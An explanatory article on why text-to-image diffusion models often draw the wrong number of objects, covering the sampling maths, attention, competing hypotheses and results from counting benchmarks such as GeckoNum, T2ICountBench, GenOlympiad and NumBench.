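# Producing the requested number of objects in text-to-image diffusion models

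## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture, and where the number can get lost

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that make a picture from a written description, the prompt, by removing noise from a random array step by step. They can draw convincing objects but often draw the wrong number of them. For the prompt "a photo of six cats", SDXL, an open model that Stability AI released in 2023, drew four. *Make It Count* (Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to illustrate under-generation, which means drawing fewer objects than the prompt asks for. Over-generation is the opposite error.

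Counting is a convenient test of whether a model follows its prompt because anyone can check the result, whereas whether a picture looks "cosy" is a matter of taste. Correct counts also matter in practice, for instance in pictures for recipes, technical documents and children's books. Newer systems still miscount. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two methods built specially for counting. Performance fell sharply as the requested count (the number of objects the prompt asks for) went up, and all nine were weak above 50.

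### From prompt to picture

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, a network trained beforehand, then turns the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail Stable Diffusion 3, which combines two versions of CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions) with the language model T5. Together they supply 154 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus one "pooled" vector that coarsely summarizes the whole prompt. Some newer models take their vectors from a general-purpose language model instead. In either case, the number word in the prompt, such as "six" or "6", enters only through these vectors, and the program never sets a variable for the number of objects.

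The picture begins as random numbers, called the starting noise. Most models do not work on pixels at this stage, because that takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, pointed out that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive. They therefore trained one network to compress images into a smaller array, the latent, and another to decode latents back into images. Stable Diffusion 3 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps 16 numbers per cell, so a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes an array of 128 × 128 × 16, about a twelfth as many numbers. The denoiser, which turns the noise into a finished latent, groups these cells into 2 × 2 patches, giving 4,096 image positions that each cover 16 × 16 pixels.

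Stable Diffusion 3 and many later models use a scheme called rectified flow. In training, the program takes the latent $x_0$ of a real image and an array of noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. Along the straight line between the two, the rate of change is $\epsilon - x_0$. The denoiser $v$ learns to predict that rate from the mixture, the time $t$ and the prompt. To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise and follows

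$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x_t, t, \text{prompt})$$

backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$ in small steps, replacing $x_t$ by $x_t - h\,v$ for a step of size $h$. Take a latent of a single number, with $x_0 = 2$ and $\epsilon = -1$. Halfway along, $x_t$ is 0.5 and the rate is −3. One step of size 0.5 then gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is the clean value. When the steps are done, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

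With a perfect prediction one step would do. In practice the denoiser cannot know which image lies behind the noise, and its training rewards it for predicting the average over all the candidates. At $t=1$ that means the average of every image that fits the prompt, and the average of thousands of photographs of six cats is a blur with no particular number of cats in it. The count has to emerge during the later steps, as the candidates narrow. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, used 28 to 50 steps for the five open models they studied. (SDXL and other older models predict the noise instead of the rate of change, but the loop is much the same.)

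If the sampler adds no further randomness, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. The program generates that noise from an integer called the seed. A researcher can therefore keep the same noise, change one word of the prompt, and see how the picture changes.

Such a change can alter the picture a little or a lot. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) replaced "lemon cake" with other cakes in Google's Imagen, kept the seed, and got pictures whose structure hardly resembled the original. With SDXL, Binyamin and colleagues found that a slightly different number word usually leaves the layout (where the objects lie and how large they are) similar. The two results do not conflict, since the models and edits were different, but they mean that keeping the seed only tends to keep the layout, and one has to check this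 for each model.

### Turning up the prompt

Left alone, a denoiser tends to follow the prompt rather weakly. Nearly all systems therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. The same network learns to work both with a prompt and without one, because the training program blanks out the prompt now and then. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues set the output of each of the three text encoders to zero with a probability of 46.4%, independently, so that all three vanish in about 10% of training steps. When the model draws, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

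$$v_{\text{guided}} = v(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[v(x_t,t,\text{prompt}) - v(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values give cleaner pictures with less variety. FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, reaches a similar result in a single pass. It takes the guidance scale as an extra input, as *Haste Makes Waste?* explains (Ziv and Sharif, 2026).

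A higher $w$ may not fix the count, because the bracket holds the effect of the whole prompt. For "a photo of six cats", it mixes the effects of "photo", "six" and "cats", and scaling it up strengthens all of them at once. If the model's response to "six" points toward the wrong count, guidance amplifies that error too.

### What attention computes

Inside the denoiser, words influence the image through an operation called attention. In SDXL and its predecessors this takes the form of cross-attention:

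$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each image position has a query, a row of $Q$. Each token has a key, a row of $K$, and a value, a row of $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each position matches each token, and dividing by the square root of the vector length $d$ keeps the scores moderate. The softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the token values under those weights.

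Suppose an image has four positions and the prompt has two tokens, "three" and "cats". Positions 1 to 3 each hold a cat and position 4 holds floor. The scores below are invented, and the weights are calculated from them with a softmax. For example, scores of 0 and 2 give the higher-scoring token a weight of $e^2/(e^0+e^2) = 0.88$.

| Position | Holds | Score, "three" | Score, "cats" | Weight, "three" | Weight, "cats" |
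|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | cat | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | cat | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | floor | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Position 1 receives 0.12 times the value of "three" plus 0.88 times the value of "cats". Adding a fourth cat at position 4 changes the bottom row to 0.12 and 0.88 and leaves the other rows unchanged. Position 1 gets the same mixture whether the picture has three cats or four, because the formula sums over tokens separately at each position and has no term that sums over objects in the image.

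The last column is the cross-attention map of "cats", the weight that each position gives to that token. A researcher can sum the column and get 3.14 for three cats and 3.52 for four, but the layer never computes this sum. The sum would also measure area rather than the number of cats, since one large cat stretched over positions 1 to 3 produces the same column as three small ones.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Speak*, make a similar argument about video models. They write that cross-attention works for local attributes but struggles with global constraints, in both cases because it matches each position separately. In the video model Wan2.1, they found sharp attention maps for nouns and diffuse ones for number words. This is suggestive, but a diffuse map is weak evidence by itself, because "three" describes no particular spot in the picture and its map would probably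 be spread out even in a model that counted perfectly.

The model also uses self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the image. Positions exchange information with each other, so a query that later enters cross-attention may already reflect what lies elsewhere in the picture. In principle, this can produce a count. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), a theoretical paper on language models, gives a construction in which a token spreads its attention evenly over all its copies. With $n$ copies, each weight is close to $1/n$, and a later layer can invert that number. However, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that without information about position, softmax attention preserves the ratio of different elements but loses their number, so it cannot distinguish three cats among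 four items from six among eight.

Neither result is about images, which add another difficulty because each cat covers many positions, perhaps 90 or perhaps 400. Even a perfect count of cat-like positions would not give the number of cats. Binyamin and colleagues argue that a model needs a separate identity for each object, even when objects are identical or overlap, and then a computation over the whole image. They found features inside SDXL that differ from one cat to the next, so the model has at least part of what it needs to count them.

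Newer models have merged the two kinds of attention. According to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on high-resolution generation, earlier diffusion transformers mainly used cross-attention, while most of the current leading ones put text and image tokens into one sequence, as Stable Diffusion 3 does. Every token can then attend to every other token. For a 1024 × 1024 picture, the sequence has 4,096 image tokens and 154 text tokens, only a few of which come from the number word. The text vectors now get updated too, which may matter for counting because the vector for "six" can take in information from the picture. But attention is still a weighted average, and if a joint-attention model counts, it must have learned to do so from its training images.

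### Where a count could fail

In this account, the number could get lost in at least five places. These are hypotheses, and each would produce different results in an experiment.

1. The text encoder may represent the number word badly. The vectors for "six" and "seven" would then be hard to tell apart, and a better encoder should improve the counts.
2. The encoder may do its job while attention fails to pass the number on to the image. One could then read the number off the text vectors, yet changing it would barely affect what the model draws.
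3. The denoiser may not keep identical objects apart. Sun and colleagues suspect that heavy compression of the latent blurs neighbouring objects together. Wadhwa and colleagues model something close to this, with requested objects competing for a finite set of image regions. While the image is still fairly empty, the expected shortfall in their model grows roughly with the square of the requested count, so asking for twice as many objects should lose about four times as many.
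4. The starting noise may imply a layout with room for a certain number of objects, whatever the prompt asks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, proposed this after finding noise that favours certain counts. If they are right, new noise should change the count more than a new number word does.
5. The training data may contain too few images with a correctly stated count. Zhao and colleagues note that natural images mostly show one to five objects, and that clutter and overlap make larger groups hard to label.

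Some direct evidence supports the role of data. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained models on artificial scenes whose contents they controlled and found counting "uniquely difficult to learn in low-data regimes". Captions also seem to matter. Esser and colleagues trained one model on images with their original captions and another on an even mix of original captions and more detailed, machine-written ones. With the mix, the success rate on the counting prompts of GenEval, an automated test of prompt following, rose from 33% to 42%. But the rate for drawing two different objects together also rose by 11 points, so the gain in counting may reflect better captions in general and have little to do with numbers.

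The hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. For example, poor captions could cause a poor encoder. The list is also probably incomplete. Yue and Vance suggest that a large number word may reach the denoiser in time and change the count, but in no consistent direction.

### Two measures of error

To test any of this one needs a score. Let $r_i$ be the requested count for image $i$ and $p_i$ the number of objects that someone, or some program, finds in it. Over $N$ images, the two basic measures are

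$$\text{exact accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[p_i = r_i], \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|p_i - r_i|$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Exact accuracy is the share of images with exactly the requested count. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss.

Suppose a model draws five pictures for "six cats" and they contain 6, 4, 6, 7 and 5 cats. Two are right, so exact accuracy is 40%. The counts are off by 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the mean absolute error is 0.8. A second model draws 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1. Its exact accuracy is better, at 80%, but its mean absolute error is worse, at 1.0. Which model is better depends on whether a near miss is useful to the user. Neither measure separates under-generation from over-generation, since the bars around $p_i - r_i$ remove the sign.

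Both also depend on $p_i$ being right. Most studies get it from a counter, a separate model that counts the objects in an image. If the counter misses a half-hidden cat, a correct picture is scored as a failure. The counter that Zhao and colleagues used counted correctly in 99.78% of their test images of rabbits pasted onto a plain grey background. When they compared two counting methods on synthetic and natural images, accuracy was substantially lower on the natural ones.

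## How often image generators draw the requested number: GeckoNum to GenOlympiad

For *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kajić, Wiles and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a set of 1,386 short prompts called GeckoNum and ran it on twelve models: DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, four versions of Google's Imagen, four of Stable Diffusion and two of Muse. (Muse fills in masked patches of an image and is not a diffusion model.) They paid people to count the objects in tens of thousands of the generated pictures. For prompts with an exact number, five people answered a question about each picture, such as "How many koalas are in the image?", without seeing the prompt, and their most common answer became the count. Across all the tasks, at least three of the five gave the same answer in over 96% of cases.

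All twelve models are old by now. The study is still useful because it changed the wording of the prompts in a controlled way.

### Exact numbers in 2024

DALL·E 3 had the highest exact accuracy, 45.2%, followed by Midjourney v6 with 42.5% and Stable Diffusion 3 with 40.0%. SDXL's accuracy was 22.8%. These averages cover both easy and hard prompts. The easiest prompts were just a number from one to ten and a noun ("7 kangaroos."). Even on these, DALL·E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points between one object and two, 9 between two and three, and another 23 between three and four.

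Every model sometimes drew more than ten objects when the prompt asked for fewer. All except DALL·E 3 also sometimes drew too few, or none at all. The Imagen models in particular tended to draw several pistachios, olives or cookies when the prompt asked for one. With pistachios, this may be because most photographs show a heap of them.

### What the rest of the sentence does

For counts of one to four, ten of the twelve models did better when the prompt spelled the number out ("four koalas") than when it used a digit ("4 koalas"). Stable Diffusion 3 was right 50.6% of the time with digits and still only 70.0% with words, while Midjourney v6 went from 64.6% to 78.4%. DALL·E 3 showed no real difference. Since the requested picture is the same either way, a gap of almost 20 points must come from how the model processes the number. This is some evidence that the problem lies in text processing,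 but it doesn't single out the encoder. As Kajić and colleagues point out, digits also occur in dates, phone numbers and expressions like "4k", so a model may have learned from its training captions that a digit often has nothing to do with how many things are in the picture.

Nine models were also more accurate with common nouns than with rare ones. One version of Muse scored 58.6% on the common nouns and 41.2% on the rare ones. The gap could mean that the models haven't learned what "three" means in general, since a model that had should do equally well with dogs and axolotls. It could also reflect difficulty drawing the rare objects, because a model that can barely draw one corkscrew will fail to draw three for reasons unrelated to number. The test used only about 40 nouns.

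Adding a second number to the prompt reduced accuracy more. In prompts like "Four axolotls and three cookies", Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy on the number two was 32.8 points lower than in prompts with a single noun, and DALL·E 3's was 19.2 points lower. People counted each kind of object separately, so the drop is not simply due to having to get two counts right at once. Adding a spatial relation ("three cats above one manatee") reduced accuracy further for every model except DALL·E 3, which often drew about the right number of objects but put them in the wrong place. The oldest Imagen model's accuracy fell from 19% to 7%. Adding colours made little difference to most models' accuracy.

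### "A few", "no" and a quarter of an apple

GeckoNum also has prompts with approximate quantities, such as "There are many books on the shelf" or "There are fewer tables than pencils". For these, people chose which of several descriptions best fitted each picture. DALL·E 3 scored 48.7%, and five of the twelve models did no better than the 24.6% expected from guessing.

For prompts about one kind of object, eleven of the twelve models were best at "many". This is weak evidence that they processed the word correctly, because a model that tends to draw too many objects will get "many" right even if it doesn't. All twelve were worst at "no". Even DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a cake without candles.

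The last group of prompts concerns parts and fractions, such as a pizza in three slices, or three apples and a quarter of another. Scores ranged from 41.1% to 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. We can learn very little from these scores because of how the images were graded. A program wrote yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and for some prompts one of the two relevant questions was only whether there were any apples. A picture of whole apples could therefore get half the marks. Kajić and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

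### The same prompts in 2025

Zhao and colleagues ran GeckoNum's simplest prompts on newer systems and again had people count. They used 80 prompts for each count up to five and 40 for each count from six to ten, with one picture per prompt. The table gives exact accuracy in per cent for three of the systems.

| Requested count | GPT-4o | FLUX.1 [pro] | Ideogram 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5 | 73.8 |
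| 2 | 100 | 95.0 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 57.1 | 31.4 |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, reliably drew the requested number of objects up to three, which no model in the 2024 test had done. At ten objects, it still failed seven times out of eight. The means weight each count equally. Averaged over all 600 prompts, GPT-4o would score 78.3%, because the easy counts have more prompts.

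With 40 pictures per count, each picture changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so the small bumps in GPT-4o's column between six and nine mean little. FLUX.1 [pro], the commercial sibling of FLUX.1-dev, rose from 20.0% at eight to 52.5% at nine, which is hard to attribute to chance. The pattern might arise because nine objects, unlike ten, fit a three-by-three grid, but Ideogram 2.0 never drew nine correctly.

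FLUX is a diffusion model, while Zhao and colleagues treat GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece. That design alone does not explain GPT-4o's lead, because SimpleAR, a small autoregressive model they also tested, averaged 9.1%.

Other tests from the same year went beyond ten objects. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) used their T2ICountBench benchmark to ask 15 systems for one to fifteen objects. They treat all 15 as diffusion models, although most are closed. Each system drew four pictures per prompt and passed if at least one had the right number of objects. Google's Imagen 3 had the best overall pass rate, 43%. Because only one picture in four had to be right, this is compatible with as few as 13% of single pictures being right, if the four pictures are independent. Pass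 rates were roughly 60–80% for one to five objects, 10–30% for six to ten, and below 10% for nearly every system from eleven to fifteen. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the five raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Accuracy depended heavily on the setting, averaging 42% across the 15 systems for objects in a home and 21% for objects in a city. Imagen 3 fell from 58% to 16%. When a prompt asked for eight trees in a city, the systems often lined the street with more than eight, presumably because city streets look like that in photographs.

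### Counting or estimating

If a system estimates numbers instead of counting, its accuracy should decline gradually as the requested count rises. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, examined this with methods from psychology. When people have no time to count, they recognize up to about four objects without error. Beyond that they estimate, and their errors grow in proportion to the number, which is called Weber's law. Testolin and colleagues modelled an ideal human estimator whose estimates have a standard deviation of 15% of the true number. If the errors follow a bell curve, such an estimator would be right on average but would answer exactly six for six objects only about 42% of the time, and exactly ten for ten objects about 26% of the time.

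They then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Large, FLUX, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. They counted the results with an object detector tuned on 4,000 hand-labelled pictures. Exact accuracy ranged from 28% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 44% for FLUX. On average, FLUX missed by a quarter of the requested count. The pattern of requested and drawn numbers correlated with that of the ideal estimator, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.91.

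The correlation is a fairly easy test to pass, since any model that draws more objects when asked for more will resemble the estimator to some degree. In other respects the models behaved quite unlike people. They made mistakes below four, and their errors depended on what they were drawing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw too few people and too many butterflies, whereas a general sense of number should err in the same way for both. So "estimation" describes how the errors grow, but the mechanism behind them is probably not human-like.

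Testolin and colleagues also applied a test from research on children. A "three-knower" produces three objects at least 67% of the time when asked for three, and less than half the time when asked for another number. By this standard Stable Diffusion 3.5 was a three-knower, FLUX and DALL-E 2 were two-knowers, and the other two models were reliable only when asked for one object.

In a few pictures, FLUX and DALL-E 2 drew the wrong number of dots but arranged them in the shape of the requested digit, such as an 8. The requested number clearly affected these images, but as a shape to draw rather than a count.

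The study is biased in the models' favour because it excluded complete failures. If the detector found no countable object, the program discarded the picture and requested another. The ranking also differs from GeckoNum's. DALL-E 3 came first in GeckoNum but had the largest errors relative to the requested count in this study. The prompts and counting methods differ, and OpenAI may have changed the system in between. Testolin and colleagues found the DALL-E models slightly worse than in their own earlier tests. Rankings of closed systems seem to be unreliable even a year later.

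Training data may be part of the problem. In the captions of two common training sets, Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, large numbers were far rarer than small ones, though round numbers such as 20 and 30 were more common than their neighbours. Some captions also gave numbers that did not match the picture. However, small networks trained on simple shapes can develop a rough sense of number even when large numbers are just as rare in their training, so rarity alone may not explain the failure.

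### The hardest prompts of late 2026

Plain requests for a few objects no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Scores on GenEval, whose counting prompts ask for at most four objects, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. Yue and Vance had people count the objects in pictures by Qwen-Image, Alibaba's open model. The count was exactly right in 94% of pictures when the prompt asked for six objects and in 50% when it asked for eight. Wadhwa and colleagues found that larger numbers remain difficult.

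*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) therefore collects 801 prompts that current models fail, divided into nine groups, one of which is "quantity and precision". A picture must first pass some easy checks, such as whether it contains the right kind of object. The strict score is then the percentage of pictures that satisfy every hard requirement in the prompt.

| System | Strict score, quantity and precision | How it makes the picture |
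|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8 | writes code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.6 | writes code |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | closed image model |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | closed image model |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | closed image model |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.3 | open diffusion model |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | open diffusion model |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.6 | open diffusion model |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | open diffusion model |

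These scores measure more than counting, because the group also covers exact ratios, precise angles and the readings of instruments such as rulers. Most prompts in the benchmark are long, with an average of 199 words. To select for difficulty, the team tried candidate prompts on five models and kept those that at least two could partly solve but fewer than three could solve fully, provided the average score was low enough. The counting prompts deliberately ask for scattered objects. The instructions for the AI agent that proposed prompts listed exact counting on a regular layout among the things current models never fail at. A typical counting task resembles one of the hand-written examples, which asks for exactly 37 red chocolate candies scattered on a wooden table, each clearly separate. GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both failed it.

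Small differences in the table are also unreliable. The percentages appear to be based on about 76 scored prompts, so Nano Banana Pro's lead over GPT-Image-2.5 would be three pictures. Hu and colleagues left a prompt out of a model's score if the automatic judge could not locate the objects, so the models were not all scored on exactly the same prompts.

None of the eleven open models scored above 3.3 on this group. Hu and colleagues list the number of sampling steps and the guidance scale for these models, which are the usual settings of a diffusion model. They do not say how Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-2.5 or Seedream 5.0 Pro work, so the better scores of these three cannot simply be credited to diffusion.

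GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are OpenAI language models that write a web page whose code draws the picture. Unlike a diffusion model, this code can store 37 in a variable and run a loop 37 times. However, an automatic judge rated the looks of GPT-6 Astra's pictures 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. A loop also does not help much with deciding what the prompt requires or where everything should go, which may be why even GPT-6 Astra failed on most of these prompts.

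### Does rewording the prompt help?

A user who gets nine watermelons instead of twelve will probably rephrase the request. Guo and colleagues tested four fixed ways of rephrasing on their 15 systems, again with four attempts per prompt.

| Wording | Example | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 watermelons | 42% |
| Grid | 12 watermelons, with a 3 row 4 column grid | 34% |
| Multiplication | 3 times 4 watermelons | 26% |
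| Addition | 5 plus 6 triangles | 23% |
| Position | 5 triangles on the left, 6 triangles on the right | 20% |

All four lowered accuracy on average. The few improvements were tiny, such as DALL·E 3's rise from 36% to 38% with multiplication. Systems tended to draw six objects when asked for "6 plus 6".

GeckoNum makes these results less surprising. The original prompt was already about as clear as it could be. The multiplication and addition templates remove the requested count, so the image model has to compute it. The position template adds a second number and a spatial relation, both of which had lowered accuracy in GeckoNum's 2024 tests. Only the grid template keeps the original number, and it did the least harm. The templates were also applied to small counts, where they turn an easy request such as "3 cats" into "1 plus 2 cats". The experiment therefore shows that these four templates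 are bad, but it is weaker evidence against rewording in general.

Another option is to list the objects one by one in the prompt ("object 1: …, object 2: …"). When Zhao and colleagues tried this with a version of FLUX.1-dev that they had fine-tuned on artificial counting images, exact accuracy over requests for 1 to 50 objects rose from 20.0% to 25.8%. Above 30 objects, it reached only 7.6%.

Hu and colleagues got a much larger gain by having a language model rewrite each prompt. GPT-Image-2.5's score on quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, and to 16.7 with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts. The smaller gain may be due to chance. When they ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice on the original prompts, its scores on this group were close (13.2 and 12.7), but its scores on another group differed by 7 points.

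The two tests disagree partly because their prompts differ in how much has to be worked out before drawing. "12 watermelons on a wooden table" contains nothing for a language model to solve. GenOlympiad's prompts are long, and the agent that wrote them was instructed to leave out at least one element of the correct picture. GPT-5.6 Sol can work out the missing element and state it plainly. This explanation fits its effect on the other groups of prompts, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on those that require a hidden calculation but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and 3D reasoning. Some of the gain on quantity and precision therefore probably comes from a better description of what to draw, rather than from the image model following numbers more accurately. GPT-Image-2.5 is also newer than any model in T2ICountBench and may handle detailed instructions better. Separating these explanations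 would require having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite plain requests like the one for twelve watermelons, which neither study did.

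## Requests for up to a hundred objects: NumBench and the problem of who counts

Most counting tests stop at ten or fifteen objects. NumBench, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in August 2026, goes up to 100. Its prompts include 1,600 kinds of object, and every number from 1 to 100 appears equally often. Of the 160,000 basic prompts, half ask for one kind of object (such as 51 raccoons) and half for two (such as 11 cats and 9 dogs).

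Each of the 160,000 basic prompts comes in four versions, for a total of 640,000 prompts. Two versions leave the layout open, and the other two ask for a grid, a scene or a random arrangement. In each pair, one version adds two or three terms such as "blurry", "cropped" or "merged". Some of the prompts with these terms are hard to score fairly, because it is unclear what a correct picture of 30 merged cats would look like.

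The team ran four methods on all the prompts, generating four pictures per prompt and 10.24 million in total. Two were the open models SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev]. The others were CountGen, which corrects the model's own layout, and Bounded Attention, which limits how much the regions of different objects influence each other. Five commercial systems (OpenAI's, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok) generated pictures for 3,200 of the prompts. The OpenAI pictures date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3, so they don't measure the performance of OpenAI's later image models.

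The table gives the scores for prompts with one kind of object. A score of 1 means no error, and 0.55 means, roughly, that the count was off by 45% of the requested number.

| Method | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |

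The specialised methods help, but CountGen's score still falls by 81% from the first range to the last. The commercial systems decline too. The best scores below 0.75 on requests for up to 25 objects, and none scores above 0.16 on requests for more than 75. When a prompt asks for two kinds of object, Bounded Attention overtakes CountGen in every range (0.641 against 0.610 for up to 25 objects), perhaps because it is better at keeping the two kinds apart.

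SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] are almost tied, which is surprising for models released two years apart. The scoring method may partly explain why they scored so closely.

Wadhwa and colleagues also ranked the factors in their design by the share of the score lost between each factor's best and worst settings, with the other factors held constant. The average loss was 81% for the count range, 57% for layout, 51% for composition (one kind of object or two) and 45% for appearance. The evidence that the count range matters most is convincing. The order of the other factors is less convincing, because picking the best and worst settings separately in each comparison makes random variation look like an effect, more so for factors with four settings than for those with two. For the four methods above, the loss from going from one kind of object to two reaches 50% only for SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], and only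 above 75 objects. Up to 25 objects, it is at most about 20%.

### A model of colliding objects

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the losses at large counts to objects competing for space. Suppose a picture has $M$ regions where an object could be seen as separate, and each of $n$ requested objects lands in one of them at random, independently of the others. Two objects in the same region merge into one.

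A given region escapes any one object with probability $1-1/M$, and all $n$ of them with probability $(1-1/M)^n$. The expected number of occupied regions is therefore $M[1-(1-1/M)^n]$, and the expected shortfall is

$$n - M\left[1-\left(1-\frac1M\right)^n\right] \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

The approximation holds while $n$ is small compared with $M$. It reflects the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of objects, each of which collides with probability $1/M$.

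A model might also place objects with some regard for those already there. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that an object goes straight to a free region, and $q = 1-\lambda$ the probability that it lands at random. If $r$ regions are occupied, the next object collides with probability $qr/M$ instead of $r/M$. The expected number of occupied regions becomes $\frac{M}{q}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{q}{M}\right)^n\right]$, and for small $n$ the shortfall shrinks by the factor $q$. With 100 regions, the two formulas give these losses:

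| Requested count | Missing, random placement | Missing, $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 9.3 |

Exact accuracy suffers much more than the average count. When objects are placed at random, ten all land in different regions 63% of the time, but 25 do so only about 4% of the time, even though the average picture still shows 22 of the 25.

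If the model is right, orderly layouts should lose fewer objects, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45 on average) than those that asked for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). This is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it, because a grid may also lead to larger objects, less overlap or a plainer background, any of which could make the objects easier for a detector to find. Wadhwa and colleagues also didn't report a matched comparison with prompts that leave the layout open, so the result doesn't show that asking for a grid helps at all, and in the tests by Guo and colleagues it made results worse.

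Collisions also cannot explain why models generate too many objects, since merging only removes objects. Nor can they explain why models draw a habitual number of objects in some scenes, such as the tree-lined city streets in the same tests. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

A fixed $M$ alone also doesn't explain how far scores drop at the top of the range. If $M$ is fixed, asking for more objects never lowers the expected number of visible ones. Even if that number stopped growing at 51, the average score would fall by only about 29% between the last two ranges, but SDXL's fell by 66% and CountGen's by 59%. So either the models draw fewer separate objects when asked for 90 than for 60, or they sometimes draw far too many, or the detectors miss more of the objects.

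### What the NumBench score measures

The score comes from three object detectors: OW-DETR, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT. Each marks the objects it finds and gives every one a confidence between 0 and 1. A program adjusts these confidences using a separate set of 5,000 images, drops the low ones, adds up the rest and averages the three sums. The result is the estimated count $\hat n_i$ for object kind $i$. With $n_i$ as the requested count and $k$ kinds of object in the prompt,

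$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|\hat n_i-n_i|}{n_i}\right)$$

Scoring each kind of object separately detects errors that the total count does not. If the prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture shows five cats, the total is right, but the score is $1-\frac12(\frac23+1) = \frac16$.

However, adding up confidences can give a wrong picture a higher score than a correct one. Suppose a prompt asks for ten cats and every detector gives each cat a confidence of 0.8. A picture with ten cats gets an estimated count of 8 and a score of 0.8, while a picture with twelve gets an estimate of 9.6 and a score of 0.96. This scoring method may be one reason why no system scored above 0.67 on a separate set of 243 prompts that all asked for fewer than ten objects.

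The cut-off for low confidences also depends on the requested count, falling steadily from 0.7 for up to three objects to 0.3 at ten, because detectors tend to give lower confidences in crowded pictures. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to decide whether models draw too few objects or too many. Like other scores based on average error, it can favour a model that always draws the same number. A model that always drew 88 objects would average about 0.93 in the top range if the detectors counted perfectly.

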